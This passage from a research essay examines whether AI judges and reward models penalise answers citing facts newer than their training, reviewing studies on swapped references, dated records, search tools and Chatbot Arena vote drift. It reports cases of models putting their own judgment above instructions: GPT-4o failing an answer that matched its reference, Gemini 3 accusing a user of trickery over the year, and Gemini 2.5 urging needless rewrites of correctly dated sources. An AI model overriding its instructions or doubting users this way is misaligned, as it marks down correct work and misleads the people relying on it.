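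The FreshQA figures put a rough limit on how often GPT-4o rejects a correct reference. Lee and colleagues used the August 2025 version, and GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023. GPT-4o's own answer disagreed with the original reference on 200 of the 452 questions. Yet when it had that reference, it accepted about 97% of the matching answers and wrongly rejected about 14. Even if all 14 were among the 200 disagreements, GPT-4o rejected at most 7% of the matching answers on those questions, compared with 65% with random swaps.

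Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5 did better still. They disagreed with 151 and 115 of the original references, respectively, and neither rejected any matching answers. These limits follow from the published tables, though Lee and colleagues don't state them. They cover every kind of disagreement, including differences of wording and mistakes by the judge, and the number that concern facts from after a judge's cutoff is unknown. Even so, given these limits, judges with a correct, up-to-date reference probably reject newer answers far less often than they reject the random swaps.

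A judge won't always have a correct reference. If the reference is out of date, as in an old benchmark, a judge that follows it will mark down the newer answer. In the survey's example, the judge has no reference at all.

### Telling the judge to follow the reference

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge more firmly what to do. Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting GPT-4o, in addition to the standard grading prompt that OpenAI published with a benchmark called SimpleQA. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

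| Prompt | FreshQA, random swaps | FreshQA, plausible swaps | SciQ, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8 | 8.4 | 48.7 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 21.5 | 7.4 | 34.1 |
| Examples of grading with swapped references | 28.4 | 9.2 | 49.2 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 35.0 | 2.1 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several attempts | 39.6 | 1.9 | 65.4 |

The direct instruction removed about a third of the gap for random swaps but little of the gap for plausible ones. Adding examples made little consistent difference. Asking for reasoning nearly eliminated the gap for plausible swaps on FreshQA, but widened it for random swaps on both FreshQA and SciQ.

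To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had graded a random swap correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly when it had to reason. In all 50, its reasoning used its own knowledge to dispute the reference. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o correctly noted that the reference was wrong, that the answer repeated the wrong name, and that the right answer was Shere Khan, but its verdict was still wrong under the instructions.

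This makes the success of the reasoning models harder to interpret. Asking GPT-4o to reason made it worse on random swaps, while the Qwen models trained to reason did much better than their counterparts. That training may teach a model to go back to its instructions as well as to reason at length, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The results on plausible swaps, where reasoning helped, are probably a better guide to how judges treat newer facts. Reasoning may not help as much when a judge has to grade surprising news.

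With another grading prompt from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap on FreshQA rose to 45.0 points for random swaps and 17.9 for plausible ones, so the wording of the standard prompt does not explain the problem either.

### Do stronger models make worse judges?

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) give further reason to doubt that judges set their own knowledge aside. They had GPT-4o grade free-text answers to questions about short passages, some of which contradicted what the answering models knew, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human, compared with 0.90 between the humans. If about half the answers were right, that difference comes to roughly three answers out of 50, so this is weak evidence.

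In one of the disagreements, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home without a dentist. The passage said that it usually can, and recommended polishing the decayed tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. The reference answer was just "Yes." A model repeated the passage, including its advice, and GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

This example is weak evidence that judges reject newer facts. GPT-4o failed to credit an answer that agreed with the passage and the reference, but most people would hesitate to mark that answer correct, for a reason unrelated to dates. Developers train chatbots to object to harmful advice, so GPT-4o might have given the same verdict even if no facts had conflicted. The example does show that a judge can apply a standard beyond the one it was given.

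Sun and colleagues also warn that stronger models may make the bias worse. They base this on GPT-5.2's answers to multiple-choice questions and did not test it as a judge. In one task, they told it to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. This was the steepest decline of any model they tested.

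The decline seems to suggest the opposite. GPT-5.2 erred in that task by following the passage when it should have relied on its own knowledge. A judge that did the same would be more likely to accept a reference that contradicts what it knows. A different result supports the warning better. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on passages with implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its knowledge. GPT-5.2 can therefore follow a passage too much or too little, depending on the task and on how believable the passage is.

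When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on grading itself, its largest gap with random swaps was 2.8 points. This is more direct evidence about judges than multiple-choice answers are, and it suggests that at least one strong model mostly avoids the problem. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different models, and neither study includes the newest ones. A developer would have to run the swapped-reference test on the judge it uses.

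Research on real updates has mostly concentrated on the models that answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asks about legislation amended after 1 November 2024, which it sets as the knowledge cutoff, and has Gemini 3 Flash Preview grade the answers against prepared ones. If that judge refused to credit a new provision, the refusal would look like a mistake by the model that answered. Separating the two would require human verdicts on the same answers, sorted by whether the law had changed after the judge's own cutoff. (*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) takes up the related matter of how judges assess whether a document is current.)

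### Real events that chatbots denied

A judge without a reference answer must rely on what it learned in training or can look up. The closest evidence for this case comes from chatbots that denied real events.

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why the United States had done it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that WIRED used the free default versions of the first three. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen."

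Perplexity also denied it. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus quotes its reply that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. When Marcus tried ChatGPT himself a couple of hours later, the mistake was gone, and he concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched it.

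If an AI judge reasoned as ChatGPT and Perplexity did, it would mark down a correct answer as misinformation. A foreign army capturing a president is also the kind of implausible claim that judges resisted most in the random swaps. But neither service was grading an answer, and two of the four chatbots got the event right. Reliable reports were already online, so the failures reflect when a chatbot searches as much as what it learned in training.

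In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. Despite the evidence Karpathy offered, it accused him of trickery and accepted the date only once it could go online and find evidence itself, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes.

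A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, describes a case closer to judging. Gemini 2.5 was reviewing a document that cited sources from 21 January and 25 March 2025. It treated these dates as a sign that the document was written from the perspective of the future, and recommended correcting the citation dates and rewriting the events as possibilities or projections. It did this even though its review gave the current date as 3 April 2025, which is later than both dates.

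This is the closest documented case to a judge that marks down newer material. It is one user's report, and the model objected to the sources' dates without claiming to know that the events were false. Still, it suggests that telling a judge today's date may not be enough.

These cases attracted attention because the models failed, so they can't show how common such failures are. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has tested chatbots more regularly. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about the claims they were checking, just before publishing their own articles. By August, they had reported 39 major errors from the first five months. In most of the examples they describe, the chatbots made the opposite mistake and accepted something false, such as an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight.

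Full Fact's examples include one new event that chatbots misidentified as an old one. ChatGPT claimed that a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station matched footage from Tel Aviv that an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024. One of the Gemini models also dated the video to October 2024. Grok wrongly identified it as a recent Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. A judge that doubted every unfamiliar claim would avoid some of these errors, but it would also deny more real events, such as the capture of Maduro. Measuring only how often a judge accepts false claims, or only how often it rejects true ones, would therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

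### Reward models that output a score

No published test appears to measure whether a conventional reward model ranks older facts above newer ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes a test that is similar in form. It uses a reward model built on Qwen3-32B to score several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" and tracks the score as each answer unfolds. The word "temporal" in the paper's subtitle refers to positions within an answer, not to dates.

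The short answer "Rome" received the highest final score. When an answer began with "It is", the score dipped, then rose sharply once "Rome" appeared. Adding the false statement "also known as The City of Love" lowered the score. Adding the true statement "also known as The Eternal City" also lowered it at first, but it then partly recovered. So this reward model responds to whether a statement is true without using a reference, even when the statement follows a correct answer.

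The Canberra example showed how that ability could work against a newer answer. But Rome has been Italy's capital since 1871, so a test using that fact can't show whether this happens. The results for AI judges don't answer the question either. Those judges accepted nearly all the answers that matched a correct reference, but a conventional reward model usually sees only a prompt and an answer, with no reference to correct what its base model learned.

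## Can a judge be given current facts instead of being retrained?

If a judge or reward model has not learned that astronomers have found more moons around Saturn, a developer can add that fact to its prompt. This might take one line, whereas retraining means collecting new comparisons and fitting the model again. An AI judge can read the line without further training. A reward model that outputs a score probably needs training on prompts that contain evidence before it can use the line well.

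### Today's date

The current date is the easiest fact to supply. A judge given the date, June 2025, and its own knowledge cutoff, 2023, could treat the claim that Saturn has 146 known moons as possibly outdated. But it can't determine from the date whether the right number is now 274 or 200. At best it will rate the drafts with 146 and 274 equally, which would leave the policy's preference for the old number unchanged. The user's report about Gemini 2.5 suggests that a judge may not do even that.

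A judge can also use facts from after the date in its prompt. For example, 274 is the wrong answer to how many moons Saturn was known to have in 2020, because that count came later. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, tested how well models keep to an earlier date. They asked questions as of a cutoff shortly before an event, and counted an answer as leakage if it gave the outcome. With a cutoff one day before the event, GPT-5.4 leaked 50% of the outcomes, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked 44%. With a cutoff 30 days before, GPT-5.4 leaked 7% and Claude 5%, but Gemini still leaked 41%.

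The wording and position of the instruction also mattered. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and an instruction placed before the question worked better than one placed after it. If judges respond to dates the same way, a bare "today is" line at the end of a grading prompt is a poor choice.

Ding and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5 models to check answers against a cutoff date. GPT-5.4 read a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, explained which claims nobody could have verified by the cutoff, and gave a verdict. The Qwen models learned to reproduce these critiques. For the smaller model, this reduced average leakage on the questions from 77% to under 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers reduced it to 36%.

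That result makes the method look better than it is. Every cutoff fell 1, 14 or 30 days before the event, so the true outcome was never an acceptable answer, and a model could score well by never naming an outcome. A second task, writing encyclopedia-style descriptions as of a past date, is harder to pass that way. On that task, leakage fell from 22% to 14% and accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. When the researchers trained on critiques that checked only whether claims were true, leakage stayed at 22%, so the attention to dates did help.

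The experiments measured what the trained models wrote, not how well they graded other answers. This training also teaches a model to reject facts for being too new. A judge would need just as many examples where the newer fact is correct because the query date is later. Without them, the training might make the judge reject correct newer answers, which is the problem it was meant to fix.

### A dated reference answer

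A reference answer gives the judge the fact itself. In Lee and colleagues' tests, judges accepted nearly all the answers that matched a correct reference, so the greater danger is a reference that has gone out of date. For example, if a reference says Saturn has 146 moons and has no date attached, nothing in it shows that the count was correct in 2023 but not in 2026.

The 312 questions on German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend* show how a reference answer can include the date a rule changed. One concerns a tenant who objected to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The reference answer says the objection was valid, but would not have been before 1 January 2025, when the law still required a signed letter. A judge with that reference can tell when an answer is wrong because it relies on the old rule. Such references take work to produce. Gemini 3 Pro Preview drafted 697 questions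 with answers, and legal experts rejected more than half of them, some for legal errors and others because the old and new rules led to the same result.

The researchers also checked their AI judge against a legal expert, who scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. Agreement was good overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). It was highest (0.82) on questions about amendments made after November 2024 and lowest (0.70) on questions governed by an older version of the law. Questions involving several old provisions fell in between.

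Agreement on the recent amendments should have been the lowest of the three if the judge had often rejected new provisions, and it was not. This is mildly reassuring, but the November 2024 cutoff was chosen to suit the models that answered, and the judge may have learned of some amendments in training. One possible reason for the lower agreement on older law is that the judge had learned the current rule, which is wrong for those questions. With 48 questions divided among three types, chance could also account for some of the difference.

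Agreement varied more with what the judge was assessing. Kappa was 0.86 for whether an answer reached the right conclusion, but only 0.55 for whether it relied on the right provisions. A developer who wants to reward answers for citing current law should therefore trust the judge less than the overall figure suggests.

### A record of what replaced what

Unlike a reference answer, which covers one question, a record of replacements can cover a whole library. But the record may have gaps, and the judge may take a gap to mean that nothing has changed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests this on internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these as numbered documents called RFCs, and its index lists which RFC replaced which. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, the standard for sending email, in October 2008.

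The researchers drew 48 such replacements from the index. Each question asked which document specified some technology as of a given date, and each answer cited one document. They wrote four items for every replacement:

- An outdated citation names the old document for a date after its replacement. The judge should object.
- A correct successor names the new document for the same date. A judge that objects to everything fails this item.
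- The same old citation at an earlier date is correct, because the new document did not exist yet. This item exposes a judge that objects to old documents without comparing dates.
- The last item cites an older document from a different pair, which a newer document has updated without replacing. The older one is still in force, so this item exposes a judge that assumes any document with a newer neighbour is obsolete.

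In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B showed why these items are necessary. It caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the best judges. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 identical citations at the earlier date, when they were correct. (Two worked examples in the prompt cut that to five.)

The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, minus any sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement. It got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it gave replacement as the reason. In some runs, the prompt also included a line from the record giving the cited document's status. With a correct record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all of them, but a simple program that looks up the citation would have done as well.

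The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". They presented the same incomplete record in several ways. The table gives the number of those 24 outdated citations that each judge caught:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning of gaps |
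|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. When they missed an outdated citation, they nearly always passed the answer without any objection. The drop also occurred when the record used the wording "no replacement recorded", which was true, so a false statement in the record can't explain it. Results were similar with a second random set of deletions, half of which were also in the first set.

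#### What a warning recovers

A warning that the record was incomplete restored almost all the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude also returned to its earlier level, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for the recovery to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Gemma recovered five of the 13 catches it had lost.

False alarms returned too. These are the numbers of older documents still in force, out of 48, that each judge wrongly called replaced:

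| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was correct about all of these documents, and nothing in the texts explicitly contradicted it. A judge that compared the two sources would have had little reason to change its verdicts. The warning seems to have made the judges stop using the record and rely on the texts again.

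The models may also have left some conflicts unreported because the reply form at first had no option for reporting them. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts it had not reported earlier.

An incomplete record can still help. If the gaps are random, these counts suggest that a judge with a record catches more outdated citations than one with only the texts, as long as the share of replacements missing from the record stays below about 7% for GPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini, and roughly a third for Claude and Gemma. The record also prevents false alarms. So a developer with a weak judge and a fairly complete record should probably use the record, while a strong judge may do better with the texts. These thresholds come from a few dozen items and would shift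 with another sample.

#### How far the result carries over

These results seem to conflict with those from the swapped references, which judges often did not follow. Plausibility may explain the difference, since judges mostly followed the plausible swaps, and it is not unusual to read that a technical standard is "in force".

Many of these replacements were probably also in the judges' training data, since some are well over a decade old. In the pilot, Gemini identified 11 of 24 outdated citations from the citation alone. But memory can't explain most of its success with the texts, because it still identified 20 of 24 when the researchers masked the document numbers. The experiment doesn't separate out replacements issued after a judge's training cutoff, where the record would matter most.

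Resemblance between the documents helped the judges a lot. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the old and new titles were nearly identical. Gemma caught 29 of those 33 from the texts but only two of the other 15, while Claude caught 30 of the 33 and seven of the 15. A new internet standard often repeats much of the abstract of the one it replaces, but an amended contract or a revised medical guideline may look quite different from its predecessor. Judges might catch fewer outdated citations in such material, even without a misleading record.

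### Retrieved documents

If nobody has compiled a record, software can look up documents for each question. What matters then is whether it finds the version for the right date. *Asking For An Old Friend* compares two ways of doing this for models that answer legal questions. One lets the model search the web. The other extracts the date from the question, discards every version of the law that was not in force then, and retrieves the closest matches from the rest. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct conclusion:

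| Model | Law that applies | Memory only | Web search | Date-filtered statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Amended after November 2024 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amended after November 2024 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | An older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An older version | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | An older version | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can be right by luck. From memory, neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave fully correct reasoning for any of the 115 questions on recent amendments. When given statutes filtered by date, both gave fully correct reasoning for about half.

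Web search had a bias toward current law. On questions governed by an older version of the law, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the facts dated from after October 2014 than when they were older. The other methods had no significant gap. A judge that relied on web search might therefore accept a current rule where an older one applies. *Asking For An Old Friend* also cites an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. Language models ranked the passages with recent dates as more relevant. The opposite failure also occurs. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work in which outdated documents led models to change answers they had previously got right.

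These experiments tested models that answer questions, but a judge faces the same problem when it has to choose which document to rely on. Filtering documents by date before giving them to the judge seems safer than having it choose between versions. The filter needs a date in the question and an archive that dates every version. Such an archive exists for German statutes but not for most subjects.

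#### Training a reward model to use the documents

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to score an answer by how well supplied documents support it. They started from 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question from ten passages, which included the passage with the answer in only some versions. An AI judge labelled the answers, and a fixed rule turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs. The rule favored answers that the passages supported when the right passage was present, and a refusal to answer when it was missing.

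Before this training, Ministral-8B ranked 59% of the test pairs correctly, not far above chance. Training on the new pairs and a general set raised its accuracy to 66%. Accuracy reached 85% when the researchers also rewrote refusals and poor answers to be about as long as the good ones. The model also improved from 54% to 70% on American housing statutes, where it had favored "yes" on almost every question. Larger models gained much less on the statutes, with Qwen3.5-27B rising only from 51% to 53%.

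This suggests that a reward model can learn to rely on documents and apply some of that ability to another country's law. But the researchers did not test changed laws, so nobody knows whether the trained model would follow a new statute that contradicts the knowledge stored in its weights. The models are also implicit reward models, the kind that performed poorly on new wording in Razin and colleagues' tests.

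The rule about refusals is a sensible protection against invented facts, but it also penalizes any answer that relies on facts too new for the archive. Suppose the archive stops in 2024 and a chatbot correctly answers that Saturn has 274 moons. The passages don't support that number, so a reward model that had learned the rule would prefer an answer that declined to give one.

### A search tool

A judge that can search doesn't need anyone to maintain an archive for it. This idea predates most of the evidence on dated judgments. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, a reward model that could call seven tools, including a calendar, a weather service and Google search. Themis first writes out whether it needs a tool. It then calls the tool, reads the result, writes a short rationale and produces a numerical score using the same kind of scoring layer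 as an ordinary reward model.

Trained for one tool at a time, Themis chose the right answer in 100% of calendar pairs, compared with 81% for an ordinary reward model built on the same base model. It scored 100% on weather, compared with 86%, and 76% on questions that needed Google, compared with 65%. When the researchers trained a single model on all the tools, the calendar and weather scores stayed at 100%, but the Google score dropped to 65%, below the ordinary model's 72%. They attributed the drop to overlapping sources in the training data, many of them from Reddit.

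These are real gains on questions where the date matters, but the test was easier than it looks. The ordinary reward model had no weather data, yet it picked the right weather report 86% of the time. GPT-4 had written the wrong answers, and they probably differed from the right ones in ways that had nothing to do with the weather. In a more convincing check, the researchers changed what the tool returned, for instance from sunny to raining, so that the answer "sunny" became wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that Themis was using the tool's result to score answers.

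Search can also make a judge worse. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) added a fact-checking score to that of a conventional reward model. Their system finds claims on which two answers differ, writes queries about them, and collects evidence either from Google or from a language model's own knowledge. With GPT-4o mini, it averaged 72.5% across three benchmarks using the model's knowledge and 70.3% using Google. On one set of knowledge questions, switching to Google lowered the score from 68% to 61%. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop. The benchmarks don't target recent facts, so search had little to add. A test limited to events after the model's cutoff might well have favored Google.

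Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had more success with long factual answers, some of which contained errors they had inserted. Their judge splits each answer into separate claims and checks them by web search. For GPT-4o with a simple prompt, search raised agreement with the correct labels from 63% to 81%. A more detailed prompt that asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first achieved most of that gain without outside evidence, reaching 78%, and search then added only two points. Writing an answer first would not work for the moons found since March 2026, because a model that has never learned of them can't write the right answer for comparison.

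The prompt in *OpenReward* (2025) encourages a judge to search arXiv for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones. After two failed attempts, the judge is to stop searching and decide by reasoning. A very recent fact is more likely than most to be missing from both sources, and the judge would then have to rely on what it learned in training. It might be better to let the judge withhold its verdict in such cases, so that the pair does not count for either answer.

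Time also limits the use of search during training, when a policy produces many answers that need scores. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a search-based reward, which took 1,056 seconds per training step, with one that makes no searches, which took 127. The faster reward relies on checklists and reward models that take about 20 hours to prepare. The paper describes this preparation as permanently reusable, but that can hold only for facts that don't change. A checklist that gave Saturn 146 moons would have needed replacing in March 2025. Checking only the claims on which two answers differ, as Peng and colleagues do, also saves time, and might take just one query for the two drafts about Saturn.

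### When evidence can stand in for new labels

For a fact with a dated public record, supplied evidence can largely replace new labels. A company whose judge reliably follows evidence can update the number of Saturn's moons from 146 to 274 in one place, without asking annotators to compare the two numbers. An ordinary reward model would first need labels that teach it to use the evidence. Those labels should stay useful longer than labels about moons, because the skill doesn't depend on any particular count. Franzone and colleagues' results on American statutes give some support for this, but only for one small model.

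Evidence helps less with conventions. A developer can write "do not open medical answers with a disclaimer" in the judge's prompt, and the judge may follow it, but someone first has to find out that users no longer want the disclaimer, which generally means asking people again. The internet standards include a similar case. All four judges objected to an answer that cited RFC 6810, because RFC 8210 describes a newer version of the same protocol. They were wrong about RFC 6810's status, since the official record lists it as still in force. But a reader who asks which document specifies the protocol might reasonably want the newer version, and the record can't show which answer readers would prefer.

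Complete evidence may still not settle a moral question. One of the German legal questions concerns a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The statutes show that this was unlawful at the time and that a change in August 2017 would have allowed it. They don't show whether the change was a good one, so knowing the date doesn't help a judging model choose between an answer that praises the new rule and one that criticises it.

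## Do human raters' standards change, and how much of the change is noise?

Suppose that in 2022 a company showed 100 annotators the same medical answer with and without an opening disclaimer, and 70 preferred the version with the disclaimer. In 2026 it repeats the comparison with 100 different annotators, and only 55 prefer that version. Users may have tired of disclaimers, but some of the drop could also come from which people were asked or from answers that vary from day to day. There is no public record of the current convention, so the company has to judge from the labels alone how much it has changed.

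The best test would have the same people rate the same answers several years apart. Nobody appears to have published such a test for chatbot answers. The closest large study keeps the models fixed while the questions vary.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses voting records from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models that the site picks, and votes that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

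Many of these models never changed, because they were dated snapshots (such as gpt-4-0314) or fixed sets of released weights. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that compared two unchanged models. They measured how the votes on each of the 2,231 model pairs shifted from month to month.

"Both are bad" made up 17.1% of the votes, and its share on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

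Voters had become harder to satisfy, but their choices between two answers were steadier. When one model was stronger than the other by more than a small margin, it won 66.7% of the votes that picked a winner. This figure had no trend from January to August 2024. Any change was probably smaller than two points in either direction (the 95% interval), whereas "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

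In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, then settled four to six points below its starting level. Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and the early ones cover few models, so the fall may not reflect voters in general. The fall could also mean that people had become worse at telling the answers apart, which would pull the share toward 50%.

### What else could have changed

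Comparing votes on similar questions, in case visitors had started asking harder ones, reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. The records give each question's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags, which a language model assigned to every question by the same criteria. On easy English questions with a single exchange, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

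These controls are crude, since together they account for only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. Questions that visitors asked repeatedly would make a better test. The rise on those questions was 1.61 points a month, but there were so few votes that the margin of error includes zero.

A company can also run an unchanged model differently, for example with new hidden instructions or a lower limit on length. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for models whose answers had stayed about the same length, and found a rise of 1.16 points a month. The site's developers changed the voting page's code 56 times. When the researchers looked only at trends between one change and the next, they found a rise of 1.03 points, or 2.61 when they counted only the eleven largest changes.

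The mix of voters also changed, perhaps from enthusiasts to sceptics. To check whether this explained the harsher votes, the researchers followed 24,508 network addresses whose votes spanned at least a month. Votes from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher. For each month later that an address first voted, its first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". An address may belong to a household or an office, but a change in who voted can't easily explain both results.

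Another possible reason for the rise is that frozen models don't learn about new events. If a visitor asked about a new prime minister in August 2024, two models from 2023 might both have named the old one, and "both are bad" would have been the right vote even by the standards of 2023. None of the controls singles out questions about recent events. Outdated knowledge probably accounts for only a small part of the rise, though. By August 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023, and it is hard to believe that so many more questions had come to depend on news the models lacked.

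The records contain no questions or answers, so they can't settle the matter or show how voters judged newer facts or conventions.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge a chatbot against the others they have used, so better models raise the standard for all of them. Their figures fit this idea. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. But the models improved almost steadily over those 16 months, so anything else that grew over the same period would fit equally well. The votes also don't show whether raters raised their standards or read more closely and caught more mistakes.

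### Absolute labels and pairwise labels

A company can ask whether one answer is good enough, which gives an absolute label, or which of two answers is better, which gives a pairwise one. Write q(a) for the quality of answer a and s for the raters' standard on the label date, and suppose that raters accept an answer with probability σ(q(a) − s). If s rises, they accept fewer answers of the same quality. When they compare a and b at one sitting, the standard applies to both answers and drops out:

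(q(a) − s) − (q(b) − s) = q(a) − q(b).

The fourteen pairs allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. If a vote of "both are bad" counts as rejecting the better answer, the acceptance rate fell from 84.5% to 76.7%, which means that s rose by about 0.50. A company might have raters accept or reject one set of answers in 2023 and a newer, equally good set in 2024, then train a reward model on both. If the model can tell the two sets apart by their wording, it will learn to score the newer answers 0.50 lower. That corresponds to a 62% chance of preferring an older answer to a newer one, even though no rater expressed that preference.

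This is another way a reward model may score newer answers lower, even if facts and conventions haven't changed. It follows from the formula and the Arena figures, but no experiment appears to have tested it on a reward model.

Something similar has happened with automatic scores. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied the Perspective API, a service that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. They rescored a public collection of about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had first scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the number above the threshold for "toxic" had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (They describe this as a 49% drop, but the counts give 46%.)

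The service's developers had retrained its model, so the drop doesn't show that people had become more tolerant. It does show that comparing scores from different dates can mislead. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, had kept each model's toxicity score from the time of testing. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in April 2023, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place out of 37. Another 23 models changed rank, even though the scores of only 13 had changed. The older scores had made some models look more toxic than newer ones.

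Chen and colleagues tested a correction on 18 of the unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. The share of "both are bad" votes on these models' pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers measured the monthly shift on pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that shift from its own results, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. A company could make the same correction by adding a fixed set of old answers to every new batch of labels. This would also remove any rise in standards that reflects what users now need, so the researchers recommend reporting the raw figure as well.

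Pairwise labels seem not to need this correction, which counts against any general claim that old comparisons become unreliable. The drift can still affect them slightly if a developer treats "both are bad" as a tie, as Chen and colleagues do when they rate the models. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes and ordinary ties stay at 19%, the increase in "both are bad" votes in the fourteen pairs would lower its overall score from about 61% to 60%.

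A more serious limitation is that the standard cancels out only because it applies equally to both answers. If people stop wanting disclaimers, q(a) − q(b) changes for every pair in which just one answer has a disclaimer. The Arena result pools hundreds of thousands of votes on all kinds of questions, so a reversal on a few topics could easily have little effect on the average. The result is good evidence that people's general sense of which answer is better stayed stable for eight months, but weak evidence about any particular convention.

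### How often people contradict themselves

To tell whether a preference has changed, we need to know how often people give different answers when nothing much has happened. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and number of past violent crimes. Every session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would not recognise them.

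The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of the five planned sessions, which were up to three days apart. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time. They did so least often when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and more often when the facts were evenly split.

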